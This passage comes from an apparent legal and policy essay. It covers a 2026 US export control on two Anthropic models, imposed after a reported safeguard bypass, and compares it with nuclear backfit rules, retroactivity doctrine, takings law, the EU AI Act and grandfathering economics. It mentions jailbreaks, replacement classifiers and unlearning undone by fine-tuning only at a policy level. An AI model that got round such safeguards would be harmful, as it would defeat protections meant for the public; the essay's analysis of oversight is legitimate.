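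*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the 26 June letter let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) says it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

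In the 30 June letter, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic, according to a DW report based on a copy seen by Reuters. The company would proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. Fable 5 returned to general use on 1 July.

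Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, with company staff to help them test. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it built in response, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

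The company had also trained a new classifier against the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and that the model it replaced was already refusing many. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Only the classifier dealt directly with the bypass. Most of the other commitments concern how Anthropic would release models that did not yet exist, so they are probably too remote from the models under review to qualify as forward fitting. But they are stronger than ordinary voluntary commitments, because Lutnick reserved the right to act if Anthropic broke them. The NRC's letter to Davis-Besse worked in much the same way.

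### An export control is a different kind of licence

A safety regulator asks whether the public will be adequately protected if a firm goes ahead, while Commerce, under export law, asks who abroad might receive an item and what they might do with it. Before 12 June Anthropic needed no export licence for either model, so Commerce had received no application and relied on no commitments from the company. The government had helped to test Fable 5 before release. iTnews reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that a person close to the company had told Reuters that officials approved the model's deployment. That reported approval is the closest thing in the case to a licensing basis, and nobody has published its terms.

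Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick's letter instead covered every foreign national in the world.

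Lawyers doubted that a foreigner who types a question into a hosted model receives an export, because the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated remote access to cloud software as something other than an export in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

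Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares chatbot access with ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is therefore hard to see why access to a chatbot should count as an export just because foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, as Commerce might argue.

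The government's better argument is that some of the models' answers are themselves subject to export law, which covers information needed to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Before the text of the letter was public, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought this arguable and called the legal framework plausible on its face. But Lutnick controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any kind of answer. A control on the weights alone would have fitted the law best, but as Rozenshtein notes, it would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

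The provisions Lutnick cited raised further doubts. One covers military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to allies as well. Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave a factual basis for the risk of such use, though it found no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on it. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for such controls.

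According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. He said it had not needed one because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-offs that licence applications do.

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The dispute over remote access therefore remains unresolved, and Commerce can presumably send another letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order.

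The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the directive as the mandatory preclearance regime that this order had disclaimed. That goes too far legally, because the disclaimer is narrow and Commerce was relying on a separate statute, but developers do seem likely to behave as if preclearance were now mandatory.

### Would it have passed the backfit rule?

If Anthropic had held a licence for Fable 5 under a copy of the nuclear rule, the regulator would first have needed a documented finding. Lutnick concluded that there was an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, but he gave no facts to support this. That is why Reuters could report that there was a reason in the letter and Bloomberg could report that there was none.

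If the danger was urgent, the lack of an analysis on 12 June is forgivable, but the lack of one later is harder to excuse. When House members pressed Kessler five weeks after the letter, Kessler said that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that assessment was the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had by then tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness, but if the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the letter treated as inadequate, the government should have explained the difference in writing.

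The legal ground would have depended on those missing facts. The compliance exception looks unavailable, because Anthropic had never promised that nobody would bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, it said that it expected narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. Officials complained that the company had not honoured the June executive order, but that order created only a voluntary process.

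If Sacks was correct that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, anyone with an account could have got dangerous help, and adequate protection would have been the right ground. If Anthropic was correct that weaker public models gave the same help, the bypass did not add to the public's risk, and the regulator would not yet have had that ground. A demand for the new classifier would then have had to pass the cost test, where so many substitutes would have counted heavily against it.

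An administration official also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government before release. This new threshold would apply to every developer and resembles a redefinition of adequate protection, which Commissioner Ostendorff thought should wait for a public rulemaking.

The reported text of the letters contains no sign that Lutnick weighed the burden of the restrictions. A finding on adequate protection would have excused him from doing so, but the burden was considerable. A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and Axios reported that allied governments' cyber capabilities suffered. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe should not depend on American models. Some security teams lost access, so the shutdown probably reduced safety somewhat as well as losing people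 money.

The government's choice of method is the weakest part of its case. The nuclear rule would ordinarily have let Anthropic choose how to restore protection, and the company had several options, such as a classifier aimed at the reported behaviour or limiting cybersecurity questions to customers it had checked. Officials say that on the Friday they offered a choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it, but Anthropic says they offered only withdrawal, within 90 minutes. The letter then imposed a nationality test that Anthropic could not carry out. Lutnick allowed the company to apply for licences, but case-by-case applications are no help to a service with a vast number of users.

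Including Mythos 5 is even odder, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little for a model that trusted partners already used with fewer safeguards. The earlier argument about the foreign entity may explain it, but that would be a separate concern that needs its own reasons and perhaps a narrower remedy, such as the list of approved partners that Commerce adopted two weeks later.

Lutnick did not say on 12 June what Anthropic had to do to end the controls. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), people familiar with the talks said officials had privately told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed the government's security concerns. The four House members asked for specific criteria and a timeline. The 30 June letter lists what Anthropic had agreed to, so the conditions became known only after the company had met them.

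### Speed, and the missing reasons

The government acted quickly. About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, whereas the NRC spent more than three months considering what to do about Davis-Besse and then dropped its order. A hosted model is much easier to switch off than a reactor, and Commerce could act through a letter that needed no hearing, interagency review or published analysis. A sceptic of the backfit rule could fairly argue that a regulator bound by nuclear procedure would not have finished drafting its order by Friday night.

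That argument would be stronger if giving reasons took much time. If the NSA really had verified the findings by Friday, an official could have written a paragraph explaining what the testers did, why the result was dangerous and what would count as a fix. The letter could have put the technique itself in a confidential annex for Anthropic. A hearing on the NRC's model would not have delayed the restrictions either, because the order would have stayed in force throughout. The hearing would mainly have made the government produce its evidence.

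The government published no reasons for the restrictions, so people speculated about its motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export control. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the aim was to punish one company or to protect national security. The White House denied any connection between the two disputes, and no connection has been shown. A written finding would have addressed the speculation much better than the denial did.

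Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage laboratories from being open with the government about their models. That may make the next failure harder to discover. Regulators learn about most weaknesses from developers and their partners, who will be more reluctant to report a minor one if they think doing so could take a product offline worldwide.

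Anthropic has started drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it. The June dispute centered on the first of these. A regulator would want its own version, because the companies writing the scale would be judged by it, but even the companies' version would have given the two sides something definite to disagree about.

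Other developers had to guess what the new standard was. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had received no export control letter, but it limited the release because the government asked it to.

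## Objections that new requirements are retroactive or unfair

The Commerce Department changed the terms three days after Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5. A licensed developer in the same position would probably call such a change retroactive. In the strict sense, a law is retroactive if it punishes or charges people for what they have already done. A law has secondary retroactivity if it governs only future conduct but lowers the value of past investments or decisions.

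Suppose a regulator discovers that unlearning has failed in a licensed model that the developer runs on its own servers. The regulator might order the developer to run classifiers from next month, and might also fine it for having relied on unlearning during the previous year, when nobody knew the method did not work. Both measures cost the developer money because of an old decision. But the developer can still respond to the order by complying or withdrawing the model, while it can do nothing now to avoid the fine.

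### Statutes that reach back

US courts presume that Congress does not intend a statute to be retroactive. The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's 1994 decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products*. Barbara Landgraf resigned from her factory job in January 1986 after a colleague repeatedly harassed her. A court found that the harassment had created a hostile workplace, but the law at the time did not entitle her to damages. Congress changed the law in November 1991, while her appeal was pending. The Supreme Court refused to apply the new remedy to the earlier harassment.

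Under the Court's test, a judge first checks whether Congress expressly said how far back the law applies. If it did not, the judge asks whether applying the law would take away rights that people had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or attach new duties to completed transactions. If so, the law does not apply to past events unless Congress clearly intended it to.

The Court added that a law is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations based on the old law. Applying a new law to decide what somebody must do from now on is not retroactive either. A developer might reply that the licence was a completed transaction and that the classifier order attaches a new duty to it. This argument seems weak, because a licence is a continuing permission. The developer would have a better argument if it had lawfully released the model's weights last year and the regulator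 now made it pay for tracking down copies.

### Rules and orders that reach back

Agencies have less freedom than Congress. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988) concerned a formula that the federal health department used to limit what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, reimbursed hospitals. The department changed the formula in 1981, and a court struck the change down because the department had not given the public a chance to comment. In 1984 the department reissued the formula, applied it to a 15-month period that had begun in July 1981, and made seven hospitals return more than $2 million.

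The justices unanimously ruled for the hospitals, holding that an agency cannot write retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power. A general power to make rules is not enough. An AI licensing statute with only a standard rulemaking clause would therefore not let the regulator write a rule in 2026 declaring that a safeguard used in 2025 had been unlawful.

Justice Scalia agreed with the result and wrote separately about the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and defines a rule as a statement of "future effect". He gave the example of a Treasury rule that taxes future income from trusts that people set up when such income was exempt. The rule makes the trusts less attractive but does not change past tax bills. The health department could likewise have applied its new formula to future payments, even if the hospitals had relied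 on the old one when signing long labour contracts.

Scalia also wrote in his concurrence that a rule with unreasonable secondary effects may be invalid as "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example if it "makes worthless substantial past investment incurred in reliance upon the prior rule". Appeals courts have since been inconsistent on retroactive rules, partly because they define retroactivity differently. An order to add a classifier that raises running costs by about 1%, as Anthropic reported for its latest design, would not come close to being invalid on this ground. An order to withdraw a new model might, and the regulator would need to show that it had considered the developer's reliance on the earlier rules and had good reasons to override it.

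Scalia pointed out that the ban covers only rules. When an agency decides an individual case, it says what the law already required, so its decision normally applies to the past. A regulator could therefore try to fine the developer by bringing a case instead of making a rule. It would claim that "reasonable safeguards" had always required protection against retraining, and that the developer had therefore been in breach.

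Courts limit this tactic by requiring fair notice. In 1995 a federal appeals court threw out a $25,000 fine on General Electric because the Environmental Protection Agency's regulations had not made clear that the company's way of handling toxic chemicals was unlawful. A developer whose regulator had reviewed and accepted its unlearning tests would have a stronger defence than General Electric did. The defence would not help a developer that hid a failed test, because it already had a duty to tell the regulator the truth.

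### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment's due process clause also protects companies against economic laws, but weakly. A law that applies only to future conduct satisfies the clause if the legislature had a rational purpose. Retroactive laws need a separate justification. In a 1976 case discussed in *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court said that a reason that justifies a law's future effects may not justify its retroactive ones, and that it would hesitate to approve retroactive liability based on deterrence or blame. The 1976 case concerned a statute that made coal companies pay benefits to former miners with black lung disease. The Court upheld the statute as a way of spreading the cost of the disease to firms that had profited from the miners' work.

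The reasoning suggests that Congress could probably make AI developers contribute to a fund for victims of an attack their models assisted, even if they released those models before the law passed. Congress could not so easily fine them for choosing unlearning, because a fine cannot deter a past choice and the developers did nothing blameworthy.

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay if it takes private property for public use, and a regulation can count as a taking if it goes far enough. In *Penn Central Transp. Co. v. New York City* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the city owed nothing to the owner of Grand Central Terminal after a landmarks law stopped the owner from building an office tower above the station. The Court said it had no set formula for such cases and named three factors that matter: the economic impact on the owner, how far the rule interferes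 with "distinct investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action.

The owner had argued that the city took all of the owner's rights to the space above the station. The Court refused to divide the property in this way and looked at the whole site, which could still earn a reasonable return. A developer whose model had to stop answering biology questions would face the same problem if it treated its biology business as separate property.

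Older cases that the Court cited are even less encouraging for licensees. In one, a town's 1958 safety ordinance stopped a company from digging below the water table, which ended a sand and gravel business that had run on the site since 1927. In another, a city closed a lawful brickyard because it was unsuitable for the neighbourhood. The Supreme Court upheld both measures without requiring compensation. In 1922, however, it ruled that Pennsylvania's ban on coal mining that would make houses sink was a taking, because the law left the company's rights to the coal nearly worthless.

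The closest parallel to a safety backfit is *Maritrans Inc. v. United States*, a Federal Circuit case about oil barges. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress required tank vessels to have double hulls. Maritrans, which owned single-hull barges, sued for compensation for 37 of them. The company had some reason to feel misled, because the Coast Guard had proposed requiring double hulls in 1980 but dropped the proposal in 1982. It did so after a study found that double hulls would prevent many spills but that retiring usable barges might bankrupt some operators.

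The government argued that barges in such a heavily regulated business did not have the protection that land has. The trial court accepted that the barges were protected property, but Maritrans still lost. According to a 2003 MarineLink report, the appeal court reasoned that Congress had let the barges operate for several years first, so the company had recovered part of its investment, and that the whole industry shared the burden.

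A licensing authority that ordered every developer with a failed safeguard to add classifiers would be in a stronger position than Congress was, because the models could stay in service. If it instead ordered one developer to withdraw a model three days after release, it could not cite years of earnings or a shared burden to defend the order. The developer would then have an arguable claim for compensation, though the danger to the public would weigh heavily against that claim.

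Even a licensee with a good takings claim would have to add the safeguard, though the regulator might have to pay compensation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government's use and disclosure of its test data. The Court ruled that a judge could not block a lawful taking for a public purpose if the owner could sue for compensation afterwards.

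The table applies these tests to the two measures against the developer.

| Test | Order to run classifiers from next month | Fine for last year's reliance on unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Statute passed by Congress | Not retroactive | Needs clear words, and may still be unconstitutional as punishment |
| Rule written by the agency | Lawful if it treats past investment reasonably | Unlawful without express power |
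| Individual case brought by the agency | Lawful on any valid ground for a backfit | Fails if the developer had no fair notice |
| Due process | A rational purpose is enough | Needs its own justification, and deterrence is a poor one |
| Takings | No compensation if the model can still earn a reasonable return | Seldom the deciding issue |

### Settling the matter in the licence

A licensee can hardly complain of a broken promise if its licence says that the terms may change. Under section 187 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now the U.S. Code's *Modification of license*, the terms of every nuclear licence may be amended when Congress changes the Act or the agency issues rules and regulations under it. The NRC's terms for a nuclear waste repository, in the Code of Federal Regulations, go slightly further and subject the licence to the Act "now or hereafter in effect".

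An AI statute could copy section 187 in one sentence, which would leave a developer with few investment-backed expectations to defend. The clause would not make it lawful to fine a developer for conduct that predates a new requirement, because a general power to amend licences is not an express power to penalise retroactively. It also would not establish when a change is worth making, which a backfit rule would do. An outcome-based condition avoids some of the dispute because the developer is already required to achieve the result.

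Under Monsanto, a regulator's promises can limit what it may later do without paying compensation. The Court held that a company in an industry that had long been the subject of public concern and regulation could not reasonably expect the government to keep its data confidential unless the government had expressly promised to. But from October 1972 to September 1978, a statute had given pesticide makers that promise for trade secrets, so disclosing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. Suppose an AI regulator attracted applicants by promising not to require new safeguards for three years, and the licensed models' refusals of dangerous requests failed after six months. The regulator could still require new safeguards, but it might have to compensate the licensees. A promise of stability should therefore exclude any requirement the regulator needs for adequate protection.

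Federal law also gives licensees some procedural protection. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a licence, it must give the licensee written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the step and a chance to show or achieve compliance. The agency can skip both if the licensee acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires otherwise.

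This provision fits poorly when a safeguard fails. Its list does not mention modifying a licence, so it may not cover the classifier order, though it probably covers an order to suspend public access until the developer has a fix. A developer that has kept all its commitments also has no breach to correct, so the chance to "achieve compliance" would mean little unless the regulator treated it as a chance to remove the hazard. If anyone with an account could get weapons instructions, the safety exception would apply and the regulator could act before giving the developer that chance.

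A licensee would have had more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026. Anthropic held no licence that the Commerce Department could suspend, so section 558(c) gave it no right to a written explanation or time to respond. Developers already face changing demands without licensing, which weakens the objection that licensing would expose them to such demands.

### Legitimate expectations in Europe

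European Union law protects legitimate expectations, which roughly means that an authority should not go back on a clear assurance after somebody has relied on it. The assurance must be precise and come from someone with the power to give it. A company cannot expect rules to stay the same if officials have discretion to change them, and its claim is weak if a careful business could have foreseen the change.

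In a 1988 case, a Dutch farmer had accepted public money to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to return, new quotas were based on each farmer's production in a year when he had produced none. The Court of Justice ruled in his favour because the authorities had encouraged him to stop and then penalised him for it. An AI developer would be in a similar position if a regulator told it to use unlearning instead of a classifier and then refused to renew its licence because it had no classifier. A developer that chose unlearning itself and obtained approval for it would have a much weaker complaint.

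European legislators often deal with this objection by giving companies time to comply. The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027. According to the rgpd.com guide *Article 111*, legislators changed other dates in the Act in 2026 but not this one. Article 111 of the Act also gave providers of older systems that generate images, audio, video or text a shorter grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial.

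The EU AI Act gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Most of them will probably have few users left by then, so the delay is closer to an exemption. It also raises the question of what counts as the same model. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that a modified version also has until 2027 if it reached the market before August 2025, while a new version of a new model must comply at once. This gives a company that keeps altering an old model after the cut-off a reason to claim that it is still the same model.

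The Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, more generously. It covers systems that were on the market before the duties begin, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type, only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed. The Act's outright bans on certain practices apply to old and new systems alike. The nuclear rule works similarly, since cost can excuse a plant from making an improvement but not from providing adequate protection.

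### The economics of exempting existing licensees

Giving existing licensees a permanent exemption is called grandfathering. Economists disagree about when it is a good idea, and much of the disagreement is about what a company does before the rules change.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what the government will do is in many respects like other business uncertainty. A firm that builds a factory takes the risk that customers' tastes will change, and nobody compensates it if they do. If the government pays for losses from new rules, or exempts old investments from them, firms have less reason to anticipate the change.

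Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on unlearning that has a 40% chance of failing within a year, or $20 million on filtering its training data, with a 5% chance of failing. If the safeguard fails, the regulator will demand a replacement that costs $60 million.

| | Unlearning | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $5 million | $20 million |
| Expected cost of replacement | 0.4 × $60 million = $24 million | 0.05 × $60 million = $3 million |
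| Total if the developer must pay for replacement | $29 million | $23 million |
| Total if the regulator exempts existing models | $5 million | $20 million |

A developer will choose filtering if it expects to pay for replacing a failed safeguard, and unlearning if it expects an exemption. Unlearning makes the public eight times as likely to end up with a failed safeguard as filtering does. This incentive only works if the developer can estimate the odds of failure, but developers usually know more about their own safeguards than the regulator does. Researchers showed in 2023 that cheap fine-tuning could remove refusals, so a careful company had some warning.

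Kaplow's comparison with ordinary business risk is less convincing for small firms. An unexpected $60 million cost that a large developer can absorb may bankrupt a start-up. The start-up also can't easily buy insurance, because the firms most eager to buy it would be those that expected to need it.

Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, gives the best economic argument for exemptions. A firm that obeyed the old rule has already reduced the harm, so changing to a new rule brings only the additional reduction. It also has to pay the cost of changing. The regulator should therefore exempt the firm if:

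harm prevented by the new safeguard − harm prevented by the old safeguard < cost of changing

Suppose a model would cause $100 million of expected harm over its life if it had no safeguards, and a new classifier costing $40 million would prevent $90 million of that harm. Requiring the classifier is clearly worthwhile for a new model. But if a licensee's existing safeguard already prevents $60 million of harm, the classifier would prevent only $30 million more, which is less than it costs, so Shavell would let the licensee keep the old safeguard.

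If research shows that the old safeguard prevents only $10 million of harm, the classifier adds $80 million of benefit, which is twice its cost. With these numbers, the exemption stops being worthwhile once the old safeguard prevents less than $50 million of harm. Past compliance therefore justifies an exemption only to the extent that the old safeguard works. Shavell's argument helps a licensee whose safeguard is sound, even if it is no longer the best available, but does little for one whose unlearning is undone by 16 steps of retraining.

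### What happened with old power plants

American coal plants are the standard example of an exemption that went wrong. In the 1970s Congress required new plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones. Hsu (2006) explains that supporters of the exemption argued that a democratic government should not change the rules in the middle of the game, that sudden demands would discourage investment, and that controls were much cheaper to install during construction. An AI licensee could make the same arguments today.

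The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, because a replacement would have to meet the stricter rules. Varadarajan (2003) reported that, more than 30 years after the Clean Air Amendments of 1970, old sources produced about two-thirds of the country's sulphur dioxide and a third of its nitrogen oxides. Many of these sources were coal plants under more lenient requirements. Huber (2011) calls the coal exemption the most notorious case of over-generous relief, and notes that in extreme cases such relief can lead to more pollution than if the law had never changed.

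An existing plant lost its exemption if the owner made "major modifications". *Struggling for Air*, by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, says the exemption discouraged utilities from updating old plants and building new ones, according to a summary in *Grandfathering Coal* (2016). The evidence on updates is mixed. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that the risk of losing the exemption made owners invest less in their plants, but no discernible effect on operating costs. Other studies have more consistently found that stricter rules for new equipment delay the replacement of old equipment.

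Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, concluded that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. This seems right, because a company that built a plant in 1965 could fairly ask for time to recover its investment, but not for 40 years.

The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems ends when their design changes significantly, so it has the same weakness as the coal rule. The maker of an old hiring tool may delay a useful safety update for fear that it will bring the whole system under the Act. An AI licensing authority could avoid this by stating that changes made only to improve safety never end an exemption.

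### A model that may last a year

A coal plant can run for half a century, while a developer may replace a frontier model within a year. Exempting existing models from new requirements is therefore less dangerous than exempting existing plants, because an exempt model soon leaves the market without anyone forcing it out. The exemption is also less valuable to the licensee, because by the time the model is replaced, the licensee will have recovered most of the money it spent on the model or will never recover it.

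Under Shavell's formula, exemption is justified more often when a model has little time left in use. Suppose the licensee with the failed safeguard will retire its model after another quarter of its planned life. The extra harm that the classifier would prevent falls from $80 million to $20 million, while most of the $40 million cost remains, so changing is worthwhile only if the licensee can also use the classifier on its next model. If it cannot, the regulator could reasonably accept a retirement date instead, provided the date is binding and the public is adequately protected until then.

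Kaplow's argument is stronger when models are short-lived. An electricity company decides how to build a plant perhaps once in a generation, and different managers are in charge by the time the rules change. A frontier developer chooses safeguards for a new model several times in a few years, and the same people see what happened to the last one. If a regulator exempts the first model whose unlearning fails, every developer will know about the exemption before it designs its next model.

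When a frontier developer's safeguard has failed, Kaplow's view therefore fits best, and the regulator should not exempt the model or compensate the company. If the safeguard still works but a better one has appeared, an exemption that ends on a fixed date within months would be sensible. Kaplow (2003) describes responses to old investments ranging from full compensation, through delay and partial implementation, to immediate or even retroactive change. Delay seems the most useful of these for models, though the AI Act's two years would be too long.

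The coal problem could still arise if models last longer than expected. Business customers sometimes build products around a particular version and ask the developer to keep it available. If that version were exempt and its successors were not, the developer and its customers would both have a reason to stay with the less safe model.

### The licensee's complaint

A developer can make a serious fairness argument without claiming that the law is retroactive. It told the regulator how its safeguard worked, the regulator's experts examined the evidence, and both sides believed the safeguard was effective. Both were wrong, but only the developer has to pay for the mistake. If the regulator can impose new requirements every few months, investors will want a higher return before they fund a licensed developer, and some of the money will go to companies that release open-weight models from countries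 without a licensing system. The public would then have less control over the most capable models.

The argument about disclosure is stronger still. A developer that attacks its own safeguards and reports a weakness gives the regulator evidence for an order, while a rival that never looks keeps its licence unchanged. If the regulator only punishes such reports, developers will make fewer of them over time. This was one worry about the government's reaction to Amazon's report on Fable 5.

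The reply to the first complaint is that somebody has to bear the consequences of the mistake. If the regulator exempts the developer, they fall on people who might die in an attack, and who had no part in the licence and earned nothing from the model. The developer also chose the safeguard and profited from the approval. That is a good reason to make it pay for a replacement, but not a reason to fine it for its past conduct.

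Firms can plan investments far better when new demands follow published criteria. Exelon won its appeal over Byron and Braidwood because the NRC had rules about when it could change its position. A developer that knows a model of a certain capability must withstand 40 hours of skilled attack can test for this before spending money on a launch. If it thinks there is a one in four chance of a $60 million replacement, it can also set aside $15 million.

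The regulator would need to take deliberate steps to avoid penalizing developers that disclose problems. It could promise not to fine a developer for a failure that the developer found and reported promptly, while still requiring the repair. It could then test every other licensee for the same weakness within days, so that the company that reported it would not be the only one paying for repairs. Requiring sworn answers to information demands would make it riskier for the others to stay silent. The company that disclosed would still start paying for repairs before a rival that kept quiet. The regulator could reduce that disadvantage by giving it more time for any work that adequate protection does not require.

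These replies are weakest against the objection that developers could face too many new requirements. Researchers publish new attacks all the time, and each could justify an order. A developer that received six reasonable orders in a year might still find it impossible to run a business. A regulator could collect the less urgent changes and impose them together at fixed intervals, perhaps twice a year, or apply them only to the next model. It would still have to order fixes for dangerous failures immediately, so the schedule would do little to help a developer with a weak safeguard.

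## Writing a rule for frontier AI: what to keep from nuclear law and what to change

The backfit rule presumes that a licensed plant is safe enough and requires the regulator to justify each new demand. Many proposals for licensing AI instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, and to keep showing it for as long as people use the model. When researchers break a safeguard, the nuclear approach would allow unrestricted use of the model until the regulator justified a new requirement, while these proposals would restrict the model until the developer showed it was safe.

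### Who has to prove what

*Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should bear the burden of proof. A regulator would set thresholds for certain risks, and developers would have to present evidence that their activities stay below them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers licensing as one of several options and calls for developers to keep monitoring a model after release and respond to what they learn.

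Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would bar the sale of advanced AI systems until they meet safety criteria, under a testing programme run by the Department of Energy (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could include licensing and "adaptive governance" (MIRI, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*).

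Hardly anybody defends the backfit rule as a model for AI, but many people support the reasons behind it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), people who would regulate uses of AI instead of models think developers should be free to experiment without "burdensome licensing regimes and thickets of technical standards". It adds that rules on uses can be just as onerous.

Some supporters of stronger regulation also want predictability. In its blueprint *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". The group wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model.

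One reason for restraint in adding requirements is that they accumulate. Each can look reasonable alone, and an official who has to justify each one in writing is more likely to notice those that add little. Developers may also be unable to prove continuously that their models are safe. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but a law requiring the company to confidently rule out misalignment would have taken those models off the market.

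The first argument against limiting a regulator's power to impose new requirements is that the limits cause delay. The NRC spent months considering an order for the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, then dropped it while the reactor's lid was corroding. An AI regulator also knows less than the developer, which has the weights, the usage logs and any failed tests it never submitted. If the regulator has to prove everything, the developer benefits from not investigating risks.

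These arguments apply to different stages of a dispute, so a rule can accommodate both. It could first require the regulator to show that there is serious doubt about a safeguard, using evidence that outsiders can gather, such as a successful attack. It would then require the developer to show that its model is still safe enough, because the developer can do that more easily than anyone else.

How strong the first showing should be depends on what it allows the regulator to do. Suppose a measure costs *C* a day whether or not the safeguard has failed, and prevents expected harm of *H* a day if it has. The measure is worthwhile if:

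probability that the safeguard has failed > *C* ÷ *H*

If a failure would cause $10 million of harm a day, blocking some biology questions at a cost of $1 million a day is worthwhile once the chance of failure passes 10%. A measure that costs $8 million a day is worthwhile only once the chance passes 80%. A legislature could use this reasoning to set a low standard of proof for light, temporary measures and a higher one for heavy measures. Officials would then not have to weigh cost each time the public's basic protection was at stake.

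### Where the nuclear assumptions fail

| Reactors | Frontier models | Change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90 in operation | Roughly five leading developers | Assess similar models together |
| A plant runs for decades | A developer may replace a model within months | Set deadlines in days, and carry requirements over to the next model |
| Most retrofits need construction and downtime | A developer can change a hosted model in hours or days | Make temporary measures easy to impose and easy to lift |
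| Most accidents start with faults or errors | Attackers search for the weakness | Test attacks that nobody has published |
| Engineers can estimate accident rates | Nobody has an accepted method | Base the minimum standard on tests |

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a policy blueprint that OpenAI published in June, estimates that there are five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. But officials who deal with the same five firms every week can easily settle matters by phone, and the other firms and the public would never learn what standard they applied.

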